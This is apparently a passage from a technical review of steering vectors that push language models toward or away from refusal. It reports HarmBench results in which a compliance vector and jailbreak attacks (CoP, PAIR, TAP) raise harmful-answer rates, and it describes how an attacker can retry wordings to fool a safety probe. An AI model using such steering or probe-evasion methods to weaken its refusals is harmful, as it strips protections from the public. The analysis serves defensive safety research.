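The compliance vector comes from 100 harmless Alpaca instructions, each paired with a refusal and a willing answer. Xiong and colleagues built it the way Lee and colleagues built CAST's refusal vector, but reversed the sign so that it points toward the willing answers. The software adds the vector at nine layers for every prompt, without using a probe.

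The harmful test prompts were the 400 requests in HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark. Xiong and colleagues first sent them unchanged, then used CoP, an automated attack that rewords requests to make them persuasive. A classifier trained for HarmBench judged whether each reply was harmful. The table shows the results before and after steering.

| Model | Harmless Alpaca prompts refused | Harmful answers, direct requests | Harmful answers, CoP attack |
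|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9% → 6% | 0% → 16% | 77% → 94.25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2% → 0% | 2% → 38.5% | 71% → 81.25% |
| Gemma 7B | 18% → 1% | 3.25% → 25.5% | 71% → 93.5% |

After steering away from refusal, Llama 3 stopped refusing two of 100 harmless prompts but gave harmful answers to 146 more of the 400 direct requests. Gemma had refused more harmless prompts to begin with and improved more on them, but it also gave 89 more harmful answers. Two other automated rewriting attacks, PAIR and TAP, also succeeded more often on Llama 2 after steering, though that test used only 50 requests. On OpenAI's newer GPT-OSS-20B, also tested with 50 requests, the rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 6% without an attack and from 62% to 84% with CoP.

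Some of the damage may come from the chosen steering strength. Xiong and colleagues picked it on Llama 3 by looking for good answers to ordinary questions and a low refusal rate on harmful ones, which favoured a push that weakened justified refusals. A developer who wanted to keep those refusals would probably have chosen a weaker push.

The small gain on Llama 3's harmless prompts is also uncertain. The classifier used to count those refusals gave unsteered Llama 3 a refusal rate of only 25% on harmful questions from another benchmark, SorryBench, whereas SorryBench's own judge gave 86%. If the first classifier misses many of Llama 3's refusals, the model may have refused more than 2% of the harmless prompts before steering. The HarmBench results come from a different classifier, so this problem does not affect them.

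### Vectors that weaken refusal by accident

Vectors unrelated to refusal can also weaken it. Xiong and colleagues built another vector from pairs of requests with and without an instruction to reply in JSON, a structured data format. It raised the rate of harmful answers to direct requests to between 11.5% and 20% on the three models. The conference abstract of *Steering Externalities* reports similar side effects from vectors meant to improve truthfulness and reasoning.

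*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) links such effects to how much a vector overlaps with the refusal direction. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) notes that removing this overlap does not fully restore safety. Its method instead learns which part of a vector reduces safety and removes that part while keeping the vector useful.

Neither repair works for SCANS or AdaSteer. A JSON vector can still produce JSON after its overlap with refusal is removed, but removing that overlap from a push away from refusal would remove the push itself. Both methods therefore have to rely on the probe to avoid pushing harmful prompts away from refusal.

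Xiong and colleagues tried to make a single vector more selective by building it from 50 harmless prompts with willing answers and 50 harmful prompts with refusals. In a test on Llama 3, the rate of harmful answers to direct requests fell from 36% with the original compliance vector to 5% with the new one. Under CoP, the rate fell from 93% to 76%, close to the 73% measured without steering. The comparison is rough because the main results give 81.25%, not 93%, for the original vector under CoP.

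Goyal and Daumé had less success with a similar idea. They included refused harmful prompts when building four other kinds of steering vector. On their larger Llama model, steering with an ordinary difference-in-means vector lowered the share of safe replies from 97% to 93% on direct harmful requests and from 55% to 27% on jailbreaks. Including harmful examples can therefore help preserve refusals of direct requests without protecting the model against jailbreaks.

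### Why the first words matter

Xiong and colleagues explain the harmful answers in two ways. The first concerns how a reply begins. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole reply is a product:

P(reply | prompt) = P(first k tokens | prompt) × P(remaining tokens | prompt, first k tokens)

Safety training seems to act mostly on the first factor. A reply that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal, and one that opens with "Sure" usually goes on to answer. A push that makes the apology less likely can therefore change the whole reply.

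To test this, they compared the steered and unsteered models' predictions for each token of harmful answers to 125 harmful requests. The predictions differed most over the first few tokens and then became more alike.

The second explanation is that steering moves harmful prompts toward the region of hidden-state space where harmless prompts lie. Suppose the model refuses when a score w · h is high enough, where h is the hidden state and w a fixed direction. Adding αv changes the score to:

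w · (h + αv) = w · h + α(w · v)

If w · v is negative, a large enough α moves the prompt below the refusal threshold. In a two-dimensional map of Llama 3's hidden states at layer 30, 60.8% of the steered harmful prompts crossed to the harmless side of a dividing line, compared with 58.2% when the JSON vector was used.

The map is weaker evidence than the token comparison. It distorts distances, as Xiong and colleagues acknowledge, and adding any vector to a hidden state will move it somewhere. The crossing also does not show that the model now represents the request as harmless, since refusal and the representation of harm can change separately.

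Both explanations suggest that a wrong assessment of the prompt would be hard to correct later. SCANS and AdaSteer assess the prompt once, before the reply begins. If the first words commit the model to a harmful answer, neither method has a second check that would reverse the steering.

### When a probe chooses which prompts to push

Xiong and colleagues pushed every harmful prompt toward an answer. A bidirectional method does this only when its probe mistakes a harmful prompt for a harmless one, so their results show what can happen after such a mistake but not how often it occurs. The prompts that a probe misclassifies are also unlikely to be typical. They may look so harmless that the model would have answered them anyway, in which case the push adds little harm. Or the model may have been refusing them because of something the probe cannot detect, in which case the push removes the only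 protection.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) provides a closer test in languages with little text online, in which models often answer harmful requests that they would refuse in English. A classifier uses the prompt's hidden state to classify it as harmful or harmless. The software then adds a harmfulness direction for harmful prompts, which makes refusal more likely, and erases that direction for prompts classified as harmless, which makes refusal less likely.

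On Llama 3.1 8B, this method made the model less safe than it was with no defence. When the classifier was trained only on ten widely used languages, refusals of harmful requests fell in all six test languages, which included Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba. The average fell from 32.5% to 24.3%, while refusals of harmless requests fell only from 5.9% to 5.2%. The method erased the refusal direction from harmful prompts that the classifier missed, which a gate that only added the direction would not have done.

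The problem came largely from the classifier. When Aziz and colleagues gave it 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each test language, Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests rose to 48.0%, well above the unsteered rate, while its refusal rate for harmless requests rose slightly, to 6.5%. The method also worked on Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, even without the extra examples.

The improved classifier still judged some harmful prompts harmless. The first column below gives their share, the second shows how many of them the steered model did not refuse, and the last gives the unsteered model's non-refusal rate for all harmful prompts.

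| Model | Harmful prompts judged harmless | Of these, not refused | All harmful prompts not refused without steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15% | 78% | 71% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9% | 91% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 80% | 67% |

Gemma shows the largest difference, but steering may not have caused all of it. Gemma might have answered the prompts that the classifier misjudged even without steering. Running the unsteered model on only those prompts would separate the two effects, but the paper does not report that comparison.

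### How many prompts would get the wrong push

On XSTest, the SCANS probe missed 5% of the unsafe questions and wrongly flagged about 10.9% of the safe ones.

Suppose a service receives 10,000 prompts, of which 1% are harmful. At these rates, the probe would send 5 of the 100 harmful prompts toward an answer and about 1,075 of the 9,900 harmless ones toward refusal.

The second number is much too high for ordinary traffic, because XSTest's safe questions are designed to sound dangerous. Under SCANS, Llama 2 7B refused fewer than 1% of TruthfulQA's questions and none of the harmless instructions in RepE-Data, so the table repeats the calculation with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

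| Prompts out of 10,000 | False-alarm rate 10.9% | False-alarm rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, pushed toward refusal | 95 | 95 |
| Harmful, pushed toward answering | 5 | 5 |
| Harmless, pushed toward refusal | 1,075 | 99 |
| Harmless, pushed toward answering | 8,825 | 9,801 |

These are counts of pushes, but a push matters only if it changes the reply. As a rough guide, Xiong and colleagues' vector for pushing toward answering raised the rate of harmful answers to direct requests by 16 to 36.5 percentage points. With the same effect, pushing all 100 harmful prompts would produce 16 to 37 more harmful answers, and pushing only the 5 that the probe missed would produce one or two, if those 5 respond like typical HarmBench requests. With the lower false-alarm rate, the push would also prevent about 200 to 1,670 refusals of harmless prompts, depending on the model.

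False alarms outnumber the replies they change, because the model would have refused some of those prompts anyway. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) tested a one-way gate whose detector wrongly flagged 21% of OR-Bench's hard prompts but almost none of XSTest's safe ones. The steered model refused 94% of the wrongly flagged OR-Bench prompts, but its refusal rate on the whole OR-Bench set rose only from 32.5% to 46.3%.

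The figure of 5 missed prompts comes from openly harmful questions, so it is less reliable for jailbreak prompts. Goyal and Daumé found that adding jailbreak text moved harmful prompts close to harmless ones in Qwen's hidden states, where a probe is more likely to misjudge them. An attacker can also try different wordings. If each had an independent 5% chance of fooling the probe, 14 attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success. Under bidirectional steering, fooling the probe also causes the model to be pushed toward answering.

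### Leaving uncertain prompts alone

Steering only toward refusal avoids this danger but cannot correct over-refusal. A third option is to use two thresholds, so that the software pushes toward refusal when the score is above the higher one, away from it when the score is below the lower one, and does nothing in between.

None of the studies discussed here tests this rule, but its effect can be estimated from the threshold sweep that Cao and colleagues ran on Llama 2 7B. If every push determines whether the model refuses, the change in replies between thresholds of 0.70 and 0.80 shows that 57 of the 200 unsafe XSTest questions and 74 of the 250 safe ones score between those values. The three-way rule would leave these questions to the unsteered model, which refused every unsafe question.

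| Rule for Llama 2 7B | Unsafe questions answered | Safe questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0 | 145 |
| One-way gate at 0.75 | 0 | 145 to 168 |
| Bidirectional at 0.75 (measured) | 13 | 23 |
| Three-way, 0.70 and 0.80 | 1 | 9 to 83 |

The ranges reflect missing information about how the unsteered model responded to particular safe questions. In the worst case, the three-way rule still corrects 62 wrongful refusals and causes one unsafe answer. SCANS corrected 122 and caused 13.

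The rule works best if most of the probe's errors have scores near the threshold. Aziz and colleagues found some evidence of this on all three of their models. Harmful prompts that the models still did not refuse lay closer to the threshold than those that steering had corrected, and harmless prompts that the models newly refused lay closer than those they still answered. However, steering had pushed some of the unrefused prompts in the right direction without effect, and a second threshold would not help with those.

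Whether to steer the model on a prompt also depends on how well it handles the prompt without steering. For prompts with a given score, let p be the share that are harmful, a the share of the harmful ones that the unsteered model answers, and r the share of the harmless ones that it refuses. Let one harmful answer be as bad as C wrongful refusals, and assume again that a push determines whether the model answers or refuses.

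Compared with doing nothing, a push away from refusal adds p(1 − a)C in harmful answers and saves (1 − p)r in wrongful refusals. It is worthwhile only if:

p/(1 − p) < r / (C(1 − a))

By the same reasoning, a push toward refusal is worthwhile only if:

p/(1 − p) > (1 − r) / (Ca)

Whenever r + a < 1, meaning the model's own decisions are better than chance, there is a gap between the two limits in which not steering is the best choice.

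For example, let C = 20, r = 0.05 and a = 0.10. The software should then push away from refusal only when the chance of harm is below about 0.3%, and toward refusal only when it is above about 32%. A bidirectional rule with one threshold would switch at 4.8%, so it would push prompts with a 1% to 4% chance of harm toward an answer, even though leaving the model unsteered would do less damage.

Jailbreaks narrow the range in which the software should do nothing, because the unsteered model answers more of them. If a rises to 0.77, the rate at which unsteered Llama 2 gave harmful answers under CoP, that range runs from about a 1.1% to a 5.8% chance of harm. Thresholds chosen for ordinary traffic would then fail to steer many attacks toward refusal.

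Even pushing toward refusal sometimes makes attacks more successful. Bosco and Srinivasan found that on Mistral 7B it raised the success rate of role-play attacks from 63.5% to 78.0%, which they attribute to replies that open with a disclaimer and then comply. Their gate also did no better overall than sending a fixed refusal message whenever the same detector fired. A developer could send such a message for prompts that score above the higher threshold and keep steering for those below the lower one.
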